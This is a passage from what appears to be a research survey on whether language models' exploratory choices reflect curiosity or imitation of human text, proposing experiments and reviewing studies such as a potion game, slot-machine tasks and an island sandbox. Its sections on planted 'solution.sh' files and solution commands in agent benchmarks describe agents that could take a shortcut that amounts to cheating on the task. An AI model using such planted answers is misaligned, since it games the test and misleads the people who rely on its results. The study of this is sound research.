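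It is less clear why the mice wanted the information. Their preference weakened when the wait was shorter. Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* mentions two explanations besides a liking for knowledge: animals may dislike uncertainty, or knowing what is coming may make waiting for it more pleasant. A mouse at either port finds out within ten seconds whether it gets water, so both ports provide the same information in the end, and a curiosity score that adds up everything learned in a trial would predict no preference. For a language model, it would be better if the uninformative option never revealed the answer.

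This kind of task separates a taste for information from the information's usefulness. It doesn't by itself separate curiosity from imitation, because people also give up rewards for useless information, and a good imitation predictor will predict that. The predictions differ when the task also takes into account which information the subject model already has. Suppose the curiosity model scores an option as wR + βG, where R is the reward in points and G is the information gain in bits. It then predicts that the subject model will give up at most βG/w points for an answer. With β = 1 and w = 0.5, that is 2 points for an answer that provides 1 bit, 1 point for half a bit, and nothing for an answer the subject model already has. The imitation predictor predicts that the subject model will give up as many points as people would for each answer, whether or not the subject model already has it.

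The main alternative explanation is that the subject model expects to use the information later. Assistants often do better in training when they gather more facts, and telling the model once that the answer "won't matter" may not override that training. The researcher can ask a separate copy of the subject model beforehand whether the answer could affect its points, and can end the episode right after the answer is given. The researcher should separately analyse episodes in which the copy answers yes.

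Another control is to remove the opportunity to learn, as Aberg and colleagues did in an experiment with people. Fifty participants learned by trial and error which pictures usually won and which usually lost, then chose between pictures in new pairs without seeing any results. When both pictures usually lost, they favoured the one they had tried more often, and the same thing happened in two other data sets with 100 people each. Uncertainty therefore affected their choices even when they could learn nothing from them.

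For a reading task, the researcher would run each menu in two versions, one in which the chosen article opens and one in which the program only records the choice. The instructions for the second version would explain that the article won't open. A curiosity model predicts that the effect of information gain will disappear in the second version. If the effect is equally strong in both, the subject model is responding to something else about the articles, such as an attractive title. An imitation predictor built from reading diaries would predict the same choices in both versions. But the researcher should also test people on both versions, because they too may stop caring about an article they can't read.

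### Invented words and rules

In an invented world, with made-up substances or creatures and arbitrary rules, the subject model has no written sequence to replay and a transition table has no counts to use. Any improvement is also easier to attribute to the episode, because the subject model starts with no knowledge of the rules. The potion game that Molinaro and colleagues gave to people and language models is a task of this kind.

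New names alone aren't enough, because the structure of the problem may be familiar. Suppose exactly one of eight made-up powders turns a liquid blue, and the subject model can test either one powder or a mixture of four. Testing one powder has an information gain of 0.54 bits, and testing the mixture has a gain of 1 bit. With a β of 2.9, the curiosity model predicts that the subject model will test the mixture 79% of the time. People who write about experiments often recommend changing one thing at a time. If 70% of people followed that advice here, the imitation predictor would give the mixture a probability of only 30%.

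But advice to split the possibilities in half is also common in text, for instance in tips on guessing games. A subject model could follow it without working out what it would learn. To check this, the researcher can change the odds. If one powder has a 50% chance of being the active one and the other seven share the rest equally, testing that powder alone yields 1 bit and testing any four together yields 0.86. Halving the list now gives the worse test, and testing one powder at a time can give the better one. Only a subject model that takes the odds into account will do well in both versions.

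Even this design wouldn't rule out a procedure learned from human text, since Lampinen and colleagues showed that copying can teach agents to experiment sensibly in new situations. The design provides strong evidence against replay but only weak evidence about where the procedure came from.

The imitation predictor needs human data from the same invented task, because no existing records cover it. Without such data, its forecasts will be close to guessing, and the comparison will unfairly favor the curiosity model. Differences from people aren't enough to show curiosity, because a subject model that misunderstood the rules would also differ from them. The researcher should therefore ask the subject model to explain the rules and predict a few results before it starts choosing. Drawing new names at random for every episode keeps the sound of a particular word from affecting the choices.

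### Something unexpected in a routine job

The tasks so far offer information as one of several explicit options. Another approach is to give the subject model an ordinary job and leave something informative where the model may come across it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing a complete solution inside standard test tasks for language model agents. In programming tasks, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In tasks involving everyday apps, they added a command to the help text, with a note that it returns the complete solution.

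They measured separately whether the agent found the solution and whether it then did anything with it. Both rates can be stated for one attempt or for several. If c of n attempts on a task found the solution, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would find it is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k attempts from n. For an agent that finds it in three of ten attempts, this gives 30% for one attempt and 92% for five. Studying curiosity requires separating the two rates, because an agent that never saw the solution didn't choose to ignore it. In the app tasks, agents saw the note in more than 90% of attempts and used the command in fewer than 7%.

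A curiosity model predicts that the subject model will stop to look at an item more often when the item would teach it more. The imitation predictor bases its forecast on what people do in the middle of similar work. Records of routine jobs probably show people mostly carrying on, so the imitation predictor should give a low chance of stopping that depends on how interesting the item looks to a person.

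A solution file is a poor test of this difference because it also helps the agent finish the job. An agent that cares only about its score has a reason to open it, and a curious agent may leave it alone because using it looks like cheating. So the item should be unrelated to the job. The best control is a second item that is just as out of place but would teach the subject model nothing. For example, the researcher could leave an unexplained file of measurements in half of the episodes, and in the other half a copy of a standard software licence that the subject model can recite. Both files need equally uninformative names, and a one-line preview should show what kind of text each contains.

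Engländer and colleagues also found that the agent's tools, the amount of reasoning and the wording of the prompt affected how often it opened the solution. The researcher should keep all three the same when changing the item.

### A bored author

An imitation predictor forecasts what a particular kind of writer would do, so changing the writer should change the choices. An experimenter can present the same menu in the diary of a bored commuter who reads only to pass the time. In an earlier example, a base model gave B a 35% chance after a commuter's diary and 85% after a researcher's notes. A curiosity model with no term for the author might give B 80% in both cases.

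Telling the models apart would then take about 7 choices in the commuter's diary and about 330 in the researcher's notes. Descriptions of curious people are therefore a bad setting for this comparison, although they are the obvious way to get a language model to explore.

If the subject model keeps choosing what it could learn from, despite the description, that counts against imitation of the described author. The opposite result is less informative, because a model that starts choosing like a bored commuter may still be curious in other settings, just as a curious person can play a bored character. Assistants are especially likely to treat the description as an instruction.

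A persistent preference could also mean that the subject model ignored the description. The researcher can check this by having the model write a short diary entry after each choice and seeing whether the entries sound like the commuter. A neutral description, such as one of the author's town, shows how much any added text affects the choices.

Varying what the author knows is more informative than varying only the author's mood. For example, when the text is an eager beginner's diary, only imitation predicts that the subject model will prefer introductions to topics it can already explain.

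### Why one design is not enough

People have written about most of these situations, in stories about strange files that turn up during a dull job and papers about agents that can't stop watching static. Some texts describe what a curious system should do in these exact tests. A subject model might recognise the test and produce the usual ending without estimating what it could learn. Invented details make recognition harder, but the plot may still be familiar.

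Instructions cause a related problem, because a subject model that explores after being told to explore may only be following the instruction. Ten and colleagues changed how people divided their time just by telling them to learn, and Engländer and colleagues got agents to use the hidden solution more often by telling them to investigate the files they found.

The researcher can deal with this by comparing options under the same instruction. Suppose that, without an instruction, a subject model opens an informative article 60% of the time and an equally strange but uninformative one 40% of the time. When told to explore, it opens them 80% and 60% of the time. The instruction explains why both rates rose by 20 points, but not the 20-point difference between the articles, which was already there. If the difference appeared only after the instruction, the evidence for unprompted curiosity would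 be much weaker.

Each design has a different weak point, so a preference that shows up in several of them is harder to explain away. Combining designs also helps. For example, a researcher can invent a world with facts that only the subject model has been told, and make the model give something up for each of them. The researcher can score these combinations by mutual information too, after adding the main alternative explanations to the list of models being compared. A task that separates curiosity from imitation but not from helpfulness will then get a lower score.

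| Design | Imitation predictor | Curiosity model (information gain) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ignorance | Prefers what would inform most people | Prefers what would inform the subject model | Two subject models with different training dates |
| Pattern or noise | Follows people, who may spend much of their time on noise | Moves to the pattern, then leaves once it is mastered | Same symbols shuffled; names swapped halfway |
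| Useless or costly information | Pays what people would pay | Pays more when the subject model would learn more | Same menu, but the chosen article never opens |
| Invented words and rules | Uses familiar rules, such as testing one thing at a time | Picks the most informative test, even when the odds change | People do the same task; new names each time |
| Unexpected item in a routine job | Mostly carries on, as people do | Stops more often for items that would teach it more | Equally unexpected item with known content |
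| Bored author | Loses interest in unfamiliar articles | Keeps its preference for informative articles | Neutral description; check that the subject model adopts the role |

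## What existing experiments show

No published study appears to have fitted a curiosity model and a text-based imitation predictor to the same choices by a language model. The closest experiments test something simpler, usually whether models explore as much as people do or as well as an ideal player would. Their results can still support or weaken an explanation. But a difference from people is not evidence of curiosity, because habit or reward-seeking could also cause it, and since people are often curious, similarity to them is not evidence of imitation. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

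### Staying with a solved problem

Molinaro and colleagues turned the potion game into text and ran five models on it 50 times each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur. Each run began with two practice attempts at every potion. The model then chose freely among the six potions 144 times, as the 175 human participants had. An unannounced test on all six recipes followed. People earned nothing extra for learning recipes.

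A potion with two ingredients has 12 possible recipes, and one with four ingredients has 24. The information gain of a first attempt is therefore 0.41 bits for the easier potion and 0.25 bits for the harder one. It rises as failures rule out recipes, reaches 1 bit when two recipes are left, and drops to zero once the player knows the recipe. A curious player who seeks information gain would therefore start with easy potions and keep trying each one until it worked, so repeating a choice and preferring easy potions do not show a lack of curiosity. The player's choices after finding a recipe are more informative.

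There was plenty of time to find all the recipes. In the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print in their paper, four potions need two ingredients and two need four, so trying every possible recipe would take at most 96 attempts.

| Player | Chose the same potion as last time | Success in free choices | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
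| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

A player who knows one recipe out of six scores 17% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe, usually for an easy potion, and then brewed that potion again and again. A liking for success or a habit of repetition can explain this, but information gain can't, because the models had nothing left to learn from that potion.

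Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case of habit. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often, although 93% of its attempts failed. Trying each possible recipe in turn would have solved that potion within 24 attempts. A choice model with bonuses for position and repetition would therefore predict most of its choices without any term for information or success. Gemini and Centaur also tended to choose from the top of the list, though much less strongly, while Qwen3 tended to choose later options.

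Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It learned nearly all the recipes and resembled people in how often it repeated a potion, chose an easy one, or went through all six in a fixed order. A curiosity model could explain how it found the recipes. But a 70% success rate over 144 turns means about 101 successes, and at most six of those were discoveries, so Gemini used about 95 turns on recipes it already knew. People rehearsed known recipes too, so an imitation predictor might explain both the discoveries and the repetition.

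Asking Gemini to reason before each choice made it switch potions more often. It repeated a potion only 30% of the time and completed an average of 4.4 full cycles through the potions, up from 1.6. Telling it to behave like a student taking part in a psychology study also made it switch more, which made its choices less like those of the human participants. It repeated a potion 33% of the time and completed an average of 10.3 cycles, compared with 2.0 for people. Neither prompt changed GPT-5's choices much.

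In another variant, Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets". GPT-5 repeated its last choice 99% of the time, Gemini did so 49% of the time, and Claude still favoured the first option in every run. Familiar stories about alchemy are therefore unlikely to explain these patterns. But people did not play this version, so there are no human choices to use in building an imitation predictor for it.

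The team also had a newer model, GPT-5.4 from 2026, play the original game in a web browser. It repeated its last choice 84% of the time, often regardless of whether the recipe had worked, and succeeded in 27% of its attempts.

In a second game, players filled fishing nets and could stay with one kind of animal or switch to another and lose their progress. Gemini held on to its goals about as long as people did. This match is hard to interpret because the human data were public, and Molinaro and colleagues can't rule out that Gemini had trained on them.

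The potion results for GPT-5, Qwen3 and Claude count against curiosity in this game, but they don't support imitation of the human players either. Gemini's results fit both explanations.

### Gathering evidence before an answer

In the potion game, the same action can bring both success and information. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that separates the two. A player has four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red and green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning points, and then names the biased one. A right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. Up to three buttons disappear at random in each round. This helps to distinguish habit from judgement, because a player whose favourite button is missing has to pick another.

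The 46 people who finished all 100 games named the right button about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for an ideal player. Guiomar and colleagues divided the shortfall into two parts. *Sampling loss* is how much worse an ideal judge would do with the player's observations than with the ideal player's. *Inference loss* is how much worse the player did than an ideal judge with the same observations. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference.

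Eight models that reasoned at length, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the reverse pattern, losing an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. Extended reasoning reduced their inference loss by 10.9 points compared with low reasoning effort, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than people, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. The poor sampling doesn't seem to be caused by too little reasoning. At high effort, the small open model gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens before each button press, and 2,000 to 5,000 before its final answer.

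Poor sampling doesn't show that a model lacks curiosity. The buttons differ so little in information gain that a model can respond to information and still sample badly. Suppose one button has a 50% chance of being the biased one and the other three are equally likely. Pressing the leading button has an information gain of 0.15 bits, and pressing any other has a gain of 0.08. With a β of 2.9, the value used in earlier examples, a curiosity model would press the leading button only 29% of the time.

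Good sampling would not show curiosity either. Guiomar and colleagues calculated that the best way to earn points is always to press the available button most likely to be biased. With the percentages in this game, that button also has the highest information gain, so the best choice in every round is the same whether a player cares only about points or only about information.

The team also fitted a statistical model to each player's choices, with terms for how the player weights early and late evidence, how strongly beliefs guide button presses, a preference for particular buttons, and a tendency to press the same one again. Each language model and reasoning setting counted as a player. The statistical model predicted held-out choices better than a simple baseline for all 38 players tested, by an average of 6.3 nats per game. But the baseline used only how often each player picked each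 button. It did not predict what people would do after the same observations, so the comparison provides little evidence about imitation.

The fits show that reasoning made sampling depend more on evidence. At low reasoning effort, the buttons GPT-5 pressed were hardly more likely to be biased than buttons chosen at random. At high effort, the button it pressed had a 61% chance of being the biased one by the end of a 15-round game. Extended reasoning also usually weakened the tendency to press the same button again.

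Centaur, which was trained on human choices, did about as badly as guessing and no better than similar Llama models without that training. It did not reproduce people's strategy in this game.

Guiomar and colleagues then examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b. Linear probes predicted which button the model would choose, with an R² above 0.8 (1 would be perfect). In one game, the evidence first favoured button C and later button A. At high effort, the activity shifted from a pattern typical of choosing C to one typical of choosing A, while at low effort it stayed near C. The probes tracked the model's choice rather than how much it could learn from that choice. The evidence is also correlational, and the shift from C to A comes from a single example game.

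Zhang and colleagues came closer to fitting a curiosity model, because their softmax includes a bonus for uncertain slot machines. They score each machine as Q + φS + ρR, where Q is its expected payoff, S is the player's uncertainty about that payoff, and R marks the machine played last. A positive φ means directed exploration, and a positive ρ means a tendency to repeat the last choice.

The study used two games that people had already played. In one, 45 people had played 20 short games of ten turns with two machines whose average payoffs stayed fixed. In the other, 31 people had played 300 turns with four machines whose payoffs drifted. The language models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each run with and without a request to think aloud, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each run at different levels of built-in thinking.

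With two machines, thinking generally increased directed exploration and made choices less random. DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had a higher φ than people, Gemini came close to the human level, and GPT-4o-mini stayed below it. With four drifting machines, the models did much less directed exploration than people, even with thinking. Thinking raised φ for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but φ remained negative.

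A positive φ is evidence that choices respond to uncertainty. It doesn't show that the model wants information for its own sake, because both people and language models were told to earn as much as possible, and trying an uncertain machine can increase later earnings. People also had a positive φ, so a model that copied them would have one too.

The fitted terms can also mislead about causes. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the same formula to three standard algorithms for such games, all three got a repetition bonus, although none has a built-in tendency to repeat choices. They repeat choices because one machine often looks best for many turns in a row. A recovery test accurately estimated a simulated average φ of 0.88 as 0.87, but the simulated players had human-like settings, so the test provides less assurance about the negative values found for language models.

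Two studies, one of button presses and one of slot-machine choices, show that reasoning can make a language model's exploration less random. Neither provides evidence for curiosity over imitation, because neither includes a predictor of what people would do next.

### Information that agents see and ignore

A curious agent should sometimes investigate things it did not expect. The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested rarely did, even when the unexpected item was the answer to their task. In AppWorld, a test set of everyday app tasks, the researchers planted a command that gave the solution. The open model gpt-oss-120b saw the command's documentation in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%. Its success rate was 40.5% without the command and 43.1% with it.

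In command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, three models from 2025 found a planted solution file in 79% to 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software, they used the file in only 6% to 17% of runs.

To check whether the agents took the solution for a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. The agents usually carried on without mentioning it, and the model found no case in which an agent rejected it out of suspicion. The agents could also use a solution when the researchers put it directly into the prompt, so they did not simply fail to understand it.

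The result therefore counts against curiosity in this setting. It also fits poorly with the idea that the agents were only pursuing a high score, since the file would have helped them get one. The best explanation may be that they were following a learned routine regardless of what they found.

The effect of extra tools supports this reading. When agents had a dedicated file editor as well as a command line, they solved more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found. This was also true of a model that had never seen the editor during its final training, whose chance of using a solution it had found fell by 14% to 48% in relative terms. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the routine comes from earlier training. More reasoning, by contrast, made agents more likely to use what they found. At low reasoning effort on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it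 found, compared with 46% at high effort.

The training experiments support the same conclusion, though not consistently. The researchers fine-tuned one model, Cohere's Command A Reasoning, on different sets of tasks. The version trained narrowly on AppWorld solved 44.2% of AppWorld tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. But the AppWorld version used the planted command in only 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the other version. Over ten attempts, it used the command at least once in fewer than 30% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the other version.

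Engländer and colleagues suggest that the training demonstrations are the cause. In an expert's record of a task, each result usually fits the expert's plan, so a model that copies such records learns to retrieve expected information and gets little practice with surprises. The model would then be imitating its training demonstrations rather than human writers in general.

A second comparison weakens the case against narrow training. On SWE-Bench, a version trained on software repair used the planted solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the version trained on command-line tasks. Training on the kind of task in the test can therefore increase use of planted solutions as well as reduce it. The researchers also tried three ways of training agents to respond to unexpected information, and none worked.

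Nobody has measured how often people doing the same jobs would stop to open the file. If most programmers would open a file called "solution.sh", a model ignoring it would be evidence against imitation of programmers as well as against curiosity. For now, the results are better explained by a learned routine than by curiosity. The model could plausibly have learned that routine by copying demonstrations, but this hasn't been tested.

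### Choices with nothing at stake

The cleanest test of a preference for information is to offer information that has no use. *Why Did Apple Fall* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes one such task. A model guesses a word with missing letters and can then ask to see the answer. It receives no reward or penalty for looking.

Besides this task, the study used two others and a questionnaire. In one task, the model chooses which of two windows to open in an imagined submarine. The fish behind the first window is known, and the fish behind the second is random. In the other task, the model chats for ten rounds with a stranger played by another language model, and the researchers count its questions. The questionnaire has 24 statements about curiosity, which people or models rate from 1 to 7.

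On the part about enjoying new knowledge, GPT-4o's self-ratings averaged 6.6, compared with 5.0 for people. All nine models scored below the human average of 4.9 on thrill-seeking, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1.6. The models' behaviour broadly matched these scores, showing more curiosity about answers and strangers than about the unknown fish.

Agreement between the questionnaire and the behaviour is weak evidence of curiosity, because a model could have learned from text how a helpful, inquisitive character describes itself and acts. The questionnaire answers also depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave very different ratings when prompted to answer as "a curious student" and as a human without emotions. Many models were also less consistent than people. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, people scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on the six parts of the questionnaire,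 while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.29 and 0.61. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reflect human data and safety training rather than an inner drive to explore.

For the questionnaire, that conclusion is reasonable, since the ratings do not depend on what the model could learn. The behavioural tasks do not settle the question. In the word game, the score is how often a model asks for the answer, so a model that always says yes gets the highest score even if it knows every word. Testing whether the model asks more often when it is unsure of its guess would be more informative. In the submarine task, a model that knows the second fish is random learns nothing lasting by looking at it, so choosing the other window is evidence against a taste for surprise but not against a preference for information gain.

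A much longer experiment gave coding assistants no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had the assistants control a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The first message was "Begin", and a program told the assistant to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the assistant's context, but notes the assistant had saved in files remained.

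The main experiment had thirteen 30-hour runs with Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had five runs each. These are the newest models in any of the experiments here, though developers have since released stronger ones.

The Claude agents climbed hills, built towers, drew shapes with cubes and invented sports. Some of this looks like deliberate inquiry. One agent noticed that a block went unusually far when thrown during a jump, and guessed that the block had picked up the agent's own speed. If so, a throw made while falling should not go as far. The agent tested this and confirmed it. Six agents discovered the jumping throw, which the designers did not know their simulator allowed.

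The agents also learned useful things. Cloos and colleagues later gave them specific goals and compared them with new agents that had no notes. In an hour, the experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point of the island, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Deleting every mention of one technique from an agent's notes reduced the number of towers it built from six to two, but did not change its results on three other goals. Another agent had falsely written that blocks could not be stacked reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed that claim.

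Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents can't simply have been replaying memorised examples, because the island was new to them and they gained knowledge there that improved their later performance. This is good evidence against replay of fixed sequences, but it doesn't rule out a search procedure learned from human text, which Lampinen and colleagues found can also work in new situations.

The saved notes meet one of the conditions that Amayuelas and colleagues set for curiosity, that learning should outlast the context window. Their condition that an agent choose actions by expected learning remains untested. The agents could learn little from much of what they did. One drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier figures to choose a new one. A score based on novelty would predict this better than information gain, because the agent already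 knew how to place cubes. An imitation predictor might also do well, because the agent drew things a person might draw, such as a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

The agents may also have simply been following instructions, because a file in all thirteen main runs described the agent as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring. Five additional Claude runs left this file out, but the tests of what agents had learned used the main runs. The island runs therefore give the richest examples of information-seeking so far, and evidence against simple replay, but they don't favour curiosity over imitation of curious people.

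### The comparison still to be made

The experiments differ in what they would need before a researcher could use them to compare the two models directly.

| Experiment | Newest models | Aim or instruction | Human choices on the same task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potions (Molinaro and colleagues) | Mostly 2025; GPT-5.4 from 2026 | Make potions | Yes, 175 people | Against curiosity for three models; Gemini fits either |
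| Buttons (Guiomar and colleagues) | 2025 | Earn points for the final answer | Yes, 46 people with full records | Neither |
| Slot machines (Zhang and colleagues) | 2025 | Earn as much as possible | Yes, 45 and 31 people | Neither |
| Planted solutions (Engländer and colleagues) | 2025 | Finish the task | No | Against curiosity; source of the routine unclear |
| Questionnaire and games (Wang and colleagues) | 2025 | None for seeing the answer | Yes, from similar tasks | Questionnaire leans towards imitation; games favour neither |
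| Island (Cloos and colleagues) | 2026 | Be curious, in most runs | No | Against replay; otherwise neither |

The potion game is the best starting point because it has human records, a text version and free choices, and Molinaro and colleagues offer their data on request. A researcher could train an imitation predictor on the 175 people's choices and calculate each potion's information gain from the recipes the subject model has already ruled out. The researcher could then test whether adding information gain to the predictor improves its forecasts of the subject model's choices.

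Most of the existing runs would be of little use for telling curiosity from imitation. A player who chose all six potions equally often would have an entropy of 1.79 nats, but GPT-5 and Claude averaged 0.12. A repetition bonus alone would predict nearly all their choices, leaving hardly anything for curiosity or imitation to explain. Gemini's runs are more promising because their entropy averaged 1.51 nats.

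The most useful turns in those runs come after Gemini has found all six recipes. Every potion's information gain is then zero, so a curiosity model without habits predicts that Gemini will choose each one a sixth of the time. People often went through the potions in a fixed order at that stage, and an imitation predictor trained on their choices could predict the next choice. Earlier turns test whether curiosity makes Gemini move on from a solved potion sooner than people do, because it has nothing left to learn from it.

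## Changing the training text or the model's internals

If information gain did improve the forecasts of Gemini's potion choices, the preference could still have come from human text or from later training. To separate these two sources, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the choices change too. The explanations predict different effects on the preference for informative options:

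| Intervention | Replay | Procedure learned from text | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exploratory text before training | Preference disappears | Preference weakens, but may survive on indirect traces | Preference returns after reinforcement learning |
| Compare stages of training | Already in the base model, mostly in familiar situations | Already in the base model, in unfamiliar situations too | Appears or grows after the base stage |
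| Suppress an internal uncertainty signal | No change | Preference shrinks | Preference shrinks |

A fourth intervention, training small models on artificial text, checks whether the fitting procedure can be trusted.

### Small models trained on simulated writers

In an ordinary recovery test, an equation generates the choices. A small language model is a harder test because it has habits that nobody wrote into an equation, yet the researcher still knows everything it was trained on. The experiment has four steps:

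1. Invent several thousand subjects and write short articles about them.
2. Create two groups of simulated readers. Curious readers choose articles by information gain, with a known β. The others follow a fixed popularity table, which gives each article the same overall share of visits as the curious readers do.
3. Write a reading diary for every simulated reader. Train one small model on the articles and the curious diaries, and another on the articles and the popularity diaries.
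4. Offer both models new menus, measure what each could learn from every option, and fit the curiosity model and the imitation predictor.

The articles should leave out some subjects that the simulated readers know and explain some that they don't know. If the model trained on curious diaries still prefers whatever would inform the diarists, it has copied their choices, but if it prefers what would inform itself, it has learned the procedure behind those choices. A clearly positive β for the model trained on popularity diaries would be a false positive.

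The test also needs a model that seeks information without having copied anyone. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents of this kind, though not language models. The network that supplied the agents' rewards had learned only from sequences of randomly chosen actions. Nobody in the data had explored on purpose, so the exploration must have come from the reward. A researcher could train a small language model with a similar reward and see whether the fit distinguishes it from the model trained on diaries.

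The experiment needs little compute, so it can be repeated dozens of times with different writers. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for a model with 10 million parameters and a billion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first stage would take about four million times as many. However, a small model may memorise sequences where a large one would learn the procedure, so the experiment can validate the method but can't show what large models do.

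### Removing exploratory text

A researcher could test for imitation directly by training one model on the full text and another on the same text with the curiosity removed. A classifier would find the questions, accounts of investigations and records of browsing to remove. If each model had a billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, it would take about 2,000 times as much compute to train as one of the small models above.

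Removing a forum thread about why pumps fail also removes facts about pumps. The filtered model would then have more to learn, which could raise its measured information gain. The comparison model's training data should therefore omit an equal amount of non-exploratory text on the same subjects. Removing 50%, 90% and 99% of the exploratory text in separate runs would show better than a single removal level how many examples the preference depends on.

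No published experiment appears to have removed exploratory text from the training data to see whether a language model stops seeking information. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar experiment that varied the amount of text discussing AI. The resulting models behaved differently, and later training weakened the effect without removing it.

Filtering out curiosity would be harder, because so much text contains traces of it. Shi and colleagues found about 669,000 genuine requests for explanation among the titles of Reddit posts from a single year. A filter that missed 5% of them would leave more than 33,000. These requests are also relatively easy to find, since each contains the word "why". A repair log, a detective story or the methods section of a scientific paper can show someone finding a gap in their knowledge and filling it without asking a question. An answer also reveals what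 somebody wanted to know, even if the filter has deleted the question. The example dialogues used in assistant training will reintroduce questions unless the researcher filters those too.

Ordinary word associations can also affect exploration. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave OLMo-3.1 32B games with three options and varied the options' names. In one slot-machine version, the model tried an average of 2.9 options in ten turns when the names were neutral codes, but only 1.5 when the names suggested an order and pointed towards the better options. A standard exploration algorithm tried all three. Filtering questions out of the training text would not remove what a model has learned about the word "first".

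Even a perfect filter would not show whether a model is curious. Lee and colleagues trained a network that explored even though none of its demonstrators had. It did so because its predictions reflected uncertainty about which machine was best. A filtered model might therefore keep trying uncertain options to get a reward. To rule this out, the test menus should include informative options that can't yield any reward.

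A filtered model might also appear to lose its preference only because it has rarely seen questions and is bad at writing them, so the test should have it choose between articles instead. The most convincing result would be a filtered model that understands the articles as well as its counterpart does but no longer favours the ones it could learn from.

### Comparing a base model with its later versions

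Comparing stages of training takes far fewer resources when the developer has released the model versions from those stages, as with Olmo 3. The researcher gives every version the same menus, measures information gain separately for each version, and estimates α and β in the combined model. The base version needs the menus as a document. Later versions should see them both in that document and in a chat, so that the researcher doesn't mistake an effect of format for an effect of training.

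Later training can increase β without adding a new interest in information. Suppose human readers would choose A and B equally often, B offers 1 bit more information, and the base version of the model has an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. The base version opens B 62% of the time. If later training only makes the model more decisive, by squaring the odds of every choice, α becomes 2, β becomes 1, and the model opens B 73% of the time. The ratio β/α is still 0.5, whereas a new preference for information would raise it.

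Research on search agents suggests that reinforcement learning often refines searching that the base model could already do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The base model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem, and the trained agent produced slightly more. A small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt had retrieved did not seem necessary for this variety, although a hardware problem ended the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. Varied queries are not enough to show information-seeking, since an agent could also vary them at random.

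*MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports a change closer to what a curiosity model predicts. After reinforcement learning, a model that answers questions about images gave more correct answers with fewer searches, and it could answer more questions without searching. A model that skips searches for facts it already knows may be responding more closely to information gain, so a drop in searches doesn't necessarily mean a drop in curiosity.

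The order of the training stages also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and tested them on school mathematics. This raised the success rate on a single attempt and the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. When supervised tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly *sharpened* the model, making it more likely to produce answers it could already reach within several attempts. A study of curiosity could use the same design to separate the effect of rewards from that of example dialogues. It should also sample the base model many times on each menu, because a behaviour that seems to arise in reinforcement learning may already occur in the base model once in thirty attempts.

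The researcher also has to know what the later training rewarded. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. One system, Search-R1, gets a reward only for correct final answers, while StepSearch also gets rewards for information gain and penalties for redundant searches. If StepSearch's choices fitted a curiosity model, the developers' reward would be the obvious reason. Huang and colleagues also distinguish recognising uncertainty, deciding to search, and judging whether a search is worth doing. Training could change one of these without changing the others, so a study should measure all three at every stage.

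Some post-training may reduce exploration. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* reports that models trained to reason often become too confident in their first choice. If an assistant seeks information less than its base model does, rewards are unlikely to be the source of its information-seeking, but they could be masking a tendency that came from text.

### Changing an internal uncertainty signal

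At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that varies with the model's uncertainty. They can then *ablate* the pattern (set it to zero) or *steer* the model by adding or subtracting the pattern while the model runs.

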